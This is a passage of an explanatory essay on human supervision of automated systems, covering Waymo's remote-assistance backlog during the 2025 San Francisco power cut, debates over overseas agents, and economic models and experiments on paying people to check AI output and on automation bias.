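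Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had far more agents per car than Waymo. It told CNBC in November 2023 that it had roughly one for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive said that agents were assisting each car 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, the 43 cars that Waymo has per agent would need 1.3 agents working without a pause, so its 70 agents could not support the whole fleet at once if its cars needed that much help. Either they need less, or many are parked or charging at any given time.

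A ratio of agents to cars therefore means little unless the company also discloses how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. Waymo says better software has materially reduced requests per mile. The remaining requests may also differ in kind. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent now. If software improves on routine cases first, agents will receive fewer requests, but the remaining ones may be harder.

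### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm they can proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

The first traffic lights failed at about noon and caused few problems for several hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reports that requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Agents fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

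Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The cars eventually drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Only 829 cars operated in the area, so many must have stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled cars.

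The delays also affected emergency services. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's first-responder hotline, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) says Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

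A simple calculation shows how a team that copes easily on a normal day can fall behind. Suppose that N cars are driving in the blackout, that each drives for t minutes between requests, and that it then waits R minutes for an answer. Each car sends one request every t + R minutes, so together they send N/(t + R) requests a minute. When agents cannot keep up, this rate equals X, the number of these requests they can answer per minute. Therefore:

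R = N/X − t

Suppose that 70 agents take one minute per request and that normal demand keeps half of them busy. The other 35 can answer 35 blackout requests a minute. If 400 cars each drive for five minutes between requests, R = 400/35 − 5, or about 6.4 minutes. About 225 of the 400 cars would be waiting at any moment. The table shows how various changes would affect this delay.

| Change | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
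|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 minutes | 225 |
| Agents work 10% faster | 4.5 minutes | 190 |
| Twice as many agents | 1 minute | 67 |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | 1 minute | 19 |

These values are only illustrative, because Waymo has not published the real ones. In these examples, a modest increase in speed can shorten the queue considerably, but reducing the number of requests helps much more. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

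Sharing agents between many cars works well when the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need the same help at once. The cars can also block each other, as law professor Bryant Walker Smith observed in a comment for Stanford CIS. He suggested that clearing the streets might require unblocking particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

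More attentive agents would have done little to prevent this backlog. A bonus for speed might have shortened it, but might also have encouraged hasty answers like the one in Austin. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, so it could avoid rewarding speed alone.

### Experiments on workload and awareness

Companies could also prepare for surges by keeping spare agents on duty, but these agents would have little to do most of the time. Experiments with military and simulated vehicles suggest that both too much and too little work can cause problems.

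In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to new targets. The personnel performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance drops markedly once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the agents in the calculation above would have been comfortable on a normal day and overloaded in the blackout. But the missile operators were responsible for all their missiles at once, whereas a Waymo agent handles one request at a time.

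Cummings and other colleagues later studied the opposite problem. Participants supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, but apparently still did well because they switched their attention back often enough. This is encouraging for remote assistance, where an alert signals when the agent needs to pay attention.

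An agent who opens a request still has to work out what is happening around an unfamiliar car. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long this takes in a 2017 experiment meant to apply to drivers of automated cars. They showed 34 people short animated clips of traffic on a monitor and asked them to recreate the scene in a top-down view. Participants placed the other cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

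Answering a yes-or-no question about a parked bus needs less awareness than that, but choosing a path through moving traffic may need as much. If agents answer within a few seconds, they may often rely on a partial understanding of the scene, and because they switch between cars, they cannot carry it over to the next request. The software can compensate by sending narrow questions and checking the answers against the car's sensors. In Austin, the question was narrow, but the software still followed the wrong answer.

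### The dispute over agents in the Philippines

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's agents worked overseas. None of the other six companies uses overseas agents. Markey and Buddy Carter, a Republican representative, raised concerns about the practice.

Markey's first objection to overseas agents is that longer delays because of the distance could leave them with outdated information. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad, so a round trip from abroad takes about 200 milliseconds longer. That would matter for remote driving, which research cited in Markey's report suggests becomes dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. It matters much less when an answer takes several seconds anyway and the car is still driving itself.

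He also objects that the overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules, requires a clean five-year driving record and certifies them separately for each type of task. Knowledge of American traffic law could matter when agents answer questions about school buses. In his report, Markey uses the Austin incident to ask whether the agent had an American licence, but he omits the NTSB's finding that the agent was in Michigan.

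In his letter to the companies, Markey warned that overseas centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). Waymo points out that agents cannot drive the cars, the connection is encrypted and another centre can take over if one fails. These measures limit the damage a hostile group could do, but the Austin case shows that a wrong answer from an agent can still affect what a car does.

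Tesla told Markey that its remote assistance creates "high-quality American jobs", while Waymo replied that its agents are few compared with the mechanics, drivers and other workers it supports in each city. Waymo also says that a mix of local and international staff helps it operate around the clock. The time difference could reduce fatigue, since 5 p.m. in San Francisco, when the December surge began, was 9 a.m. the next day in the Philippines. Waymo has not said whether it schedules overseas agents to cover the American night.

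San Francisco officials were sceptical about relying on people so far away in an emergency, and at a hearing in March 2026 city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Waymo how it could justify this. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, answered that the agents' location "had no implications" for the power cut. The backlog began when requests increased, which supports his answer, but Waymo has not published response times by location for that evening.

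### Pay and contract status

Markey did not ask about wages, and none of the companies gave a figure. Aurora said that its agents are employees who can receive an annual bonus, shares and benefits, but did not say what they must do to earn the bonus. Tesla also employs its agents directly. Waymo supervises the outside contractors that oversee its agents in the Philippines.

A low wage by American standards could still be an efficiency wage in the Philippines. Under the no-shirking condition, companies probably need a smaller wage premium for this job than for safety drivers, because they can detect poor work more easily. Waymo logs every interaction and checks a sample for quality. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification for live work until they complete more training. This gives agents a reason to be careful, but it could make them slow or overly cautious if retraining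 reduces their pay or threatens their job.

No public data show whether location or contract status affects the quality of remote agents' answers. A simple comparison of Waymo's two workforces would be misleading, because the American agents handle all the most complex emergencies and might make more mistakes for that reason alone. The two groups also differ in employer, country, licence and probably pay, so a real difference in quality would be hard to attribute to any one of these.

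Waymo could test this more easily than most employers. It could randomly assign similar requests to agents in each location and compare their accuracy and speed. It already trains agents with replays of real events, and it could insert these replays into live work as tests. To isolate the effect of contract status, it would need to compare direct employees and contractors in the same country with similar pay and training.

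### New rules

California has addressed one of the failures from the power cut. From 1 July 2026, a state law requires robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The law does not set a standard for how quickly agents must answer the cars.

On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo needed to expand. The regulator's staff had first asked for more information about how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the December power cut, but the staff ruled its concerns outside the scope of the review. The existing requirements for these plans set no minimum number of agents. A wider process to develop rules for robotaxis was still open.

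The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 31 March that he had asked the national road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. He also promised a bill with reporting requirements and standards for agents' location, qualifications and communication delays. Data on how often cars send help requests, how long agents take to respond and how often agents are wrong would be more useful for judging the quality of the work than where they are based.

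## Why paying for correct results fails as AI becomes more accurate

As robotaxi software improves, the people who supervise it have fewer mistakes to catch. Economists have found that this can make supervisors' attention more expensive to buy. They reached this result mathematically, by assuming that a worker weighs the effort of checking against the money it brings in, and then working out what the worker will do under different pay rules.

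Suppose a company hires someone to check an AI's output and pays them whenever the final result is correct. If the AI is nearly always right, the worker will nearly always get paid, whether or not they check anything. Careful checking takes effort on every task but changes the result only when the AI is wrong. To make checking worthwhile, the company has to offer a large reward and pay it even for results that needed no correction.

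Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to a summary of the research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm might respond by delaying adoption of the AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It might do so even if a person and an AI would do the best work together.

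### Paying for each correct result

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extended the result to a much wider range of pay rules. Their model uses four quantities, and the letters e and q have different meanings here from those in the no-shirking condition:

- p is the AI's error rate, the share of tasks on which its output is wrong.
- e is the worker's effort on each task, from 0 (accepting the output unread) to 1.
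- q(e) is the chance that the worker notices and corrects an error when there is one.
- c(e) is the cost of that effort to the worker, in dollars.

The final result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses it, so the share of correct results is 1 − p + p·q(e). If the company pays R for each correct result, the worker chooses the effort that maximises

R[1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e)

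A little more effort raises the chance of payment by p·q′(e), where the prime mark means the rate of change. The worker keeps adding effort until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost, which happens when

R·p·q′(e) = c′(e), or R = c′(e) / [p·q′(e)]

For a given level of effort, p is the only term on the right that varies, so the reward must grow in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks do not solve the problem, because a company that checks one result in ten, and pays only for those, has to offer ten times as much for each.

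In a simple case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If the company wants an effort of 0.5, enough to catch half of the AI's errors, the formula becomes R = 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct result | Expected pay per task | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 |

The effort costs the worker only 12.5 cents a task. Nearly all the money pays for results that the AI would have got right anyway. Each time the AI's errors become ten times rarer, the reward becomes ten times larger, so the cost of catching one error rises about a hundredfold.

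These figures hold only if pay cannot be negative. If the company could fine workers instead, a $500 fine for each wrong result would produce the same effort at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and fines would average only 25 cents a task. A basic wage of 37.5 cents a task would cover both the fines and the effort. But a single missed error would then wipe out the wages from more than 1,300 tasks. Few people could afford that risk, and fines, like deposits, would tempt employers to make false accusations. Dismissal is a more common way to impose a large loss, but the no-shirking condition implies that this threat also weakens as errors become rarer.

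### More complicated pay rules

Instead of a fixed reward per result, a company could, for example, pay a bonus that rises steeply as a worker approaches perfect accuracy. Yin and colleagues proved a weaker limit for all rules under which pay depends only on accuracy and never falls as accuracy rises.

Let x be the share of correct results and U(x) the value to the worker of the pay they can expect at that accuracy. To sustain a given effort, the rule must satisfy

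p·q′(e)·U′(x) ≥ c′(e)

The share of wrong results, 1 − x, equals p[1 − q(e)]. Using this to replace p gives

U′(x) ≥ C/(1 − x), where C = c′(e)[1 − q(e)]/q′(e)

As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, each further gain must bring a larger increase in pay. The sum of these increases over all possible error rates grows with log(1/p). If the worker values each extra dollar less than the one before, the company must pay even more.

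In the example, C is 0.25, so the minimum expected pay is 0.25 × ln(1/p) dollars a task, where p is the error rate. That is 58 cents at an error rate of 10 per cent, $1.15 at 1 per cent and $1.73 at 0.1 per cent. The minimum has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that most companies could easily afford it, whereas the simple reward per result rises steeply.

Even the weaker limit has an exception. The proof requires one pay rule to sustain the effort at every possible error rate, but a company that knows p can design a rule for that rate alone. Suppose p is 0.1 per cent and the company pays $824 for every batch of 1,000 tasks that contains no wrong results. If the worker must choose one level of effort for the whole batch, as the model assumes, the worker's most profitable choice is 0.5. That gives a 61 per cent chance of earning the bonus, so the expected cost is 50 cents a task, well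 below the supposed minimum of $1.73.

Under this scheme, the worker has a 39 per cent chance of receiving nothing for 1,000 tasks. The company must also find out whether all 1,000 results are correct, and if it could do that cheaply, it would have little need for someone to check the AI.

### Paying workers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying for errors that the company has planted itself, which they call sentinel tasks. Threat image projection at airports already plants tests in a similar way, though mainly to measure and train screeners. For a random share of tasks, ρ, the company replaces the AI's output with a wrong one. It knows the right answer to these tasks, and it pays a bonus, b, each time the worker corrects one. The worker now chooses the effort at which

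ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

The formula for e no longer includes p, the AI's error rate. If the company plants errors in 5 per cent of tasks and pays $10 for each one caught, then e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The worker catches half of the planted errors and earns an expected bonus of 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents a task. Planting errors in 1 per cent of tasks and paying $50 for each one caught would have the same effect.

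The company must also pay to make the tests and for the time workers spend on them. More importantly, even an affordable scheme may not be worth the money. At 25 cents a task, the company spends about $5 for each real error its workers catch when p is 10 per cent, $50 when it is 1 per cent, and $500 when it is 0.1 per cent. A firm that would lose only $100 from an error should therefore stop paying for this much checking long before its AI reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy, but a firm whose errors could kill someone should continue.

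Companies could also reduce the cost of checking by choosing an AI whose mistakes are easier to anticipate. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but all its errors fall within an identifiable tenth of the tasks. The error rate among those tasks is 10 per cent, so a reward of $5 is enough, and the company pays it for only a tenth of the work. Its average cost falls from $49.75 to less than 50 cents a task, without planted tests. Cachon therefore argues that knowing when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in is a valuable skill.

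Planted tests need a known right answer, which some work does not have. People who help to train chatbots, for example, may be asked which of two replies they prefer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing bonuses on whether each person's answers are consistent with one another. It also calculates how quickly different bonuses approach the result the company could achieve if it observed quality directly. Using four times as many test items closes about three-quarters of the remaining gap if pay rises in proportion to measured quality, but only a little more than half if workers receive a fixed bonus for passing a threshold.

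### Whether workers would behave this way

In a simulation based on a US election survey, Yin and colleagues' scheme produced estimates as precise as those from the alternatives for about 80 per cent less money. But the simulated workers followed the model's assumptions, so the result cannot show how real people would respond.

People do not work only for money. Suppose that, in the example, professional pride is worth 30 cents to the worker for each unit of effort. The worker would then choose an effort of 0.3 without any reward. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the company could raise that to 0.5 by paying $200 per correct result instead of $500. If pride were worth 50 cents, the worker would choose 0.5 without a reward. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but its summary gives no supporting measurements.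 A doctor who checks a scan may care a great deal about the patient, while someone who checks thousands of product labels has less reason to care about each one.

Workers also need to know how often the AI is wrong. If the company pays $50 per correct result because p is 1 per cent, but the worker believes it is 0.1 per cent, they will choose an effort of 0.05 instead of 0.5. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time between projects. In the model, workers who overrate the AI may withdraw so much effort that they and the AI together achieve less as it improves, while those who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

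Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to how reliable an AI seems. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI made confident predictions. Planted tests should make a mistaken belief about p matter less, because the bonus depends on how often the company plants errors, and the company can tell workers that number.

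The scheme would fail completely if workers could recognise planted tests before making any effort, since they would then check nothing else. Yin and colleagues suggest using errors the AI made in the past, or altering its current output to resemble its usual mistakes. Past errors look natural, but a company may not have many of them, and as the AI improves they may stop resembling the errors it still makes. Altered outputs are easier to produce, but workers may more easily recognise them as tests.

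If workers can partly tell tests from ordinary tasks, the incentive weakens but still works. If they think an ordinary task has a 4 per cent chance of being a test, instead of 5 per cent, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Raising the bonus to $12.50 would restore it. However, workers would also try harder on tasks that looked like tests, so the company's test scores would overstate how well they catch real errors.

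In some jobs, employers cannot safely plant errors to test workers. They can test airport screeners and remote assistants this way without endangering anyone, but to test a safety driver, they would have to make a moving car drive incorrectly.

Vigilance research gives the strongest reasons to doubt the model, which assumes that workers can sustain any effort they choose and that maximum effort catches every error. Mackworth's participants missed signals even when they were trying. If tiredness doubles the cost of effort late in a shift, the $10 bonus produces an effort of only 0.25, and the company has to pay $20 to restore it to 0.5. If the worker cannot concentrate any harder, no bonus will help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses designed to discourage overreliance on AI improved people's results but also increased their mental load, so they completed fewer tasks.

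Planted tests might still help tired workers, even without a bonus. When the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, planting errors in 5 per cent of tasks raises the share of wrong outputs to about one in 20. This could improve detection by reducing the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss errors more often when they are rare.

### Giving people the final decision

A company could also try to motivate people by changing who makes the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a worker and an AI that both look for the best option, such as a route for a truck or a candidate for a job. The AI finds it with probability A. The worker finds it with a probability equal to their effort, e, but may prefer a different option from the company.

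Let the worker's favourite option be worth 1 to them and the firm's favourite be worth β, which is between 0 and 1. If the cost of effort is again e²/2, the worker chooses

e = 1 − A when the AI has the final decision

e = 1 − βA when the worker has the final decision

When the AI decides, the worker's effort matters only if the AI fails to find an answer. Effort also gives a worker who has the final decision a chance to replace the AI's choice with one they prefer. If A is 0.8 and β is 0.5, giving the worker the final decision raises their effort from 0.2 to 0.6.

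To get this effort, the firm must sometimes accept the worker's favourite option instead of its own. If the worker's favourite is worth 90 per cent as much to the firm as its own favourite, the firm can expect 86 per cent of the maximum value when the worker decides and 84 per cent when the AI does. If it is worth only half as much, the firm can expect 62 per cent when the worker decides and 82 per cent when the AI does, so the AI should decide.

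A more reliable AI always reduces effort in this model, so it can leave the firm worse off. In the 90 per cent example, a worker with no AI would make the maximum effort and produce 90 per cent of the maximum value. An AI with the final decision would have to succeed about 89 per cent of the time to match that. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might deliberately use a less reliable AI. It might even choose one biased towards options the worker dislikes, so that the worker tries harder to avoid them.

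Authority motivates people in this model only because they want something different from what the AI would choose. When β is 1, the worker and the firm agree about the best option, and the worker's effort is the same whoever decides. A hiring manager may have strong preferences about whom to employ, but a safety driver and the company both want to avoid a crash, so the theory gives little reason to expect that more authority would make safety drivers attentive. Uber's operator in Tempe looked at her phone even though she could have taken control at any time.

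### When firms stop asking for careful work

If careful work becomes too expensive to motivate, an employer may redesign the job so that it no longer requires any. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, modelled this choice. Their worker makes either a high effort, which always produces good work, or a low effort, which produces good work with probability s. The firm sees only the result, and it cannot pay less than zero when the result is bad. To make high effort worthwhile, it must pay at least

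(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − s)

for good work. The important assumption is that AI reduces the cost of low effort more than the cost of high effort. Studies of writing and customer service support this, since AI helped people reach an acceptable standard more than it helped them excel.

Suppose good work is worth $40 an hour to the firm, low effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the worker's next-best alternative is worth $8 an hour after allowing for effort. Before AI, high effort costs the worker $10 and low effort $6, so the firm has to pay $4/0.2, or $20. With AI, the costs fall to $9 and $3, and the required wage rises to $6/0.2, or $30.

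| Per hour | Careful job before AI | Careful job with AI | Low-effort job with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $20 | $30 | $11 |
| Worker's gain after effort | $10 | $21 | $8 |
| Average value of the work | $40 | $40 | $32 |
| Firm's profit | $20 | $10 | $21 |

The firm switches to the low-effort job, which gives it an extra $1 and costs the worker $2. Without AI, the low-effort job would have earned the firm only $18, so it would have kept the careful job. If the worker's alternative were worth $9.50, the firm would still switch, but its profit would fall to $19.50, and both it and the worker would be worse off than before AI. In that case the firm might prefer to ban AI, but workers can often use it without permission.

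This is closely related to the contracting paradox. If low effort means accepting the AI's output unread, then 1 − s is the AI's error rate, and the wage needed for careful work grows in proportion to 1/p. A company may respond to a more accurate AI by keeping a person in the job but no longer paying them enough to check anything.

Fahn and colleagues suggest that better alternatives for workers, such as more generous unemployment benefits, could preserve careful jobs. In the example, the careful job already pays well above the worker's alternatives, so improving them doesn't change its wage, but the firm must pay more for the low-effort job. In the no-shirking model, by contrast, better alternatives always make careful work more expensive, because workers lose less if they are fired. The models differ because Fahn and colleagues assume that the firm punishes bad work by withholding pay instead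 of firing people.

### When less checking makes sense

Some of the decline in effort may be appropriate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated how long someone should check an AI's work if they care as much about the consequences of an error as about their own time. Such a worker has no conflict with their employer, so any remaining decline in checking cannot be shirking.

Suppose that it takes an average of T minutes to find an error, that a found error takes F minutes to fix, and that a missed one costs D minutes later. After V minutes of checking, the chance that an error is still undetected is exp(−V/T). The expected total time spent on checking, fixing and later damage is

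V + pF + p·exp(−V/T)·(D − F)

This total is smallest when

p·exp(−V/T) = T/(D − F)

The left side is the share of results that still contain an error after checking, and the right side does not depend on p. A sensible checker therefore leaves errors in the same share of results however accurate the AI is, until the AI's error rate falls below T/(D − F). Below that threshold, checking takes more time than it saves. If T is 5 minutes, F is 10 and D is 600, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent.

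| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of results still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |

When an AI improves from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy, the work becomes much faster but no more accurate. To make the work more accurate, a company would then have to make errors easier to find, for example by having the AI show where each figure came from. This supports Cachon's view that faster inspection tools would help.

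A checker who wrongly believes the AI is reliable will appear efficient. With the same figures and a high enough true error rate, someone who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does will save about 12 minutes a task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once the later damage is counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A manager who judged checkers by speed would therefore reward the mistake that loses more time. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below the 0.85 per cent threshold, a company would need to check 352 results and find no errors.

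Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, not people. One AI model checked financial summaries containing nine figures each, and its instructions stated the costs of checking and of missing an error. At those costs, checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of the summaries contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 per cent of reviews it checked either every figure or none. When the true rate was 30 per cent but Lijo told the reviewer it was 3 per cent, the reviewer checked about seven fewer figures and let errors through in 22.5 per cent of summaries, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

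These results confirm that an AI reviewer can follow the cost calculation in its instructions. They provide little evidence about human checkers, who have to estimate the costs themselves, get tired and bored, and may be paid in ways unrelated to the damage a missed error causes.

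## Experiments on people who check AI recommendations

Economic models predict that people will check an AI less carefully as it becomes more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this prediction on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and chose which applicants to interview based only on their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could mark every decision as right or wrong.

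He randomly assigned the recruiters to receive advice from an AI that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time, or to receive no advice. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise on 12 applications, with feedback. Everyone earned their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 that rose with their accuracy. Because all four groups had the same bonus scheme, the experiment shows how people paid partly for accuracy respond to better advice, but not whether the bonus helped.

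The table gives the results for the other 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI did one percentage point better than those with the 85 per cent AI. Dell'Acqua concluded that firms may sometimes get better decisions from a less accurate AI, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence, the difference was borderline statistically significant.

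Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the experiment does not quite show that better AI made people lazier. The two AI groups differed because recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were working out whether to believe advice they knew was often wrong. Recruiters in every group opened about the same number of sections of each application.

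Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI with 85 per cent accuracy would have done much better alone. Recruiters rejected its advice about 26 times in 100 and were right 74 per cent of the time, so about 18 of those rejections must have been mistakes and only about 8 can have corrected an error. Their main problem was therefore that they could not tell when the AI was wrong, and extra effort might not have solved that.

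Dell'Acqua's economic model assumes that a person who makes an effort always decides correctly. If avoiding the effort is worth a tenth as much to them as a correct decision, they make it only when the AI leaves them less than 90 per cent sure. They make no mistakes with a useless AI, because they always check, or with a perfect one, because they never need to. Mistakes happen only when the AI's quality is between these extremes, which is why a better AI can lead to worse decisions. But recruiters without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time, so effort was far from guaranteeing a correct decision.

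Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the company as "very pleased" with one AI's candidates and "pleased" with the other's. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

Other experiments support only part of Dell'Acqua's claim. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), an interview with Moehring, describes disappointing results when researchers gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), people agreed with a weaker AI's top suggestion in 45 per cent of tasks and were right 79 per cent of the time. With a stronger AI, they agreed in 64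 per cent of tasks and were right 78 per cent of the time. Some of the extra agreement is natural, because a better AI makes more correct suggestions. People seem to have failed to benefit from the stronger AI's extra accuracy, but using it did not make their decisions clearly worse.

### Bonuses for deciding without the AI

People may also accept an AI's advice because deciding for themselves takes effort that earns them nothing extra. *When Thinking Pays Off* sets out when this happens. Let a be the AI's chance of being right and h the person's. Let k be the cost of the person's effort, and g the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The person accepts the AI's advice if

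a ≥ h − k/g

Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time, earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and working out an answer costs them 1 penny in effort. They will accept the advice of any AI that is right at least 63 per cent of the time, even if it is less accurate than they are. If they also earned a bonus of 1.25 pence (k/h, the effort cost divided by their accuracy) for each correct answer they reached independently, they would follow the AI only when it was at least as accurate as they were.

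Holstein, Hemmer and their colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs that people classified better than the AI, ten that the AI classified better, and ten on which the two performed similarly.

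Each participant received £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more under one of three payment rules. One group of 60 earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they chose to classify the photograph themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, but could earn a "dynamic bonus" of 6 pence for independent answers when the AI's confidence was low.

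| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but some only pretended to judge for themselves. Participants could choose to classify a photograph themselves and then enter the answer the AI had just shown them. This happened with 45 per cent of answers in the group with the fixed bonus, compared with 17 per cent in the group with no bonus. Some of these people must have really agreed with the AI, but others admitted that they did it for the money.

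The dynamic bonus improved accuracy by about seven percentage points on photographs where people had an advantage over the AI and by about six where the AI had the advantage. Where the two were evenly matched, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.3 to 59.9 per cent. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, or about 0.09 of a standard deviation, although a simple average across the three kinds of photograph would have risen by about four points. The researchers report the one-point rise as highly significant after weighting some participants more than others. In a simple comparison of two groups of 60, a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The evidence that reliance on the AI fell is much stronger, because the fall was over 1.3 standard deviations.

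The dynamic bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in the number of photographs completed. Multiplying the number completed by the accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with the dynamic bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. An employer who wants the most correct answers would therefore have no reason to use the dynamic bonus, but it makes more sense where a wrong answer does more harm than a late one.

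This bonus also depends on the AI's ability to identify answers that might be wrong. It gives people no extra reason to look for errors the AI makes with confidence, such as the failure of Uber's software to predict a collision. Companies could use planted tests for such errors, because the tests do not require knowing in advance which of the AI's answers are doubtful.

### Accountability

Employers can also hold people accountable for their decisions without tying pay to each one. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students made fewer errors in using the aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

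In an earlier study by the same group, however, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also feel responsible without being told to, in which case an employer's instructions would have less effect.

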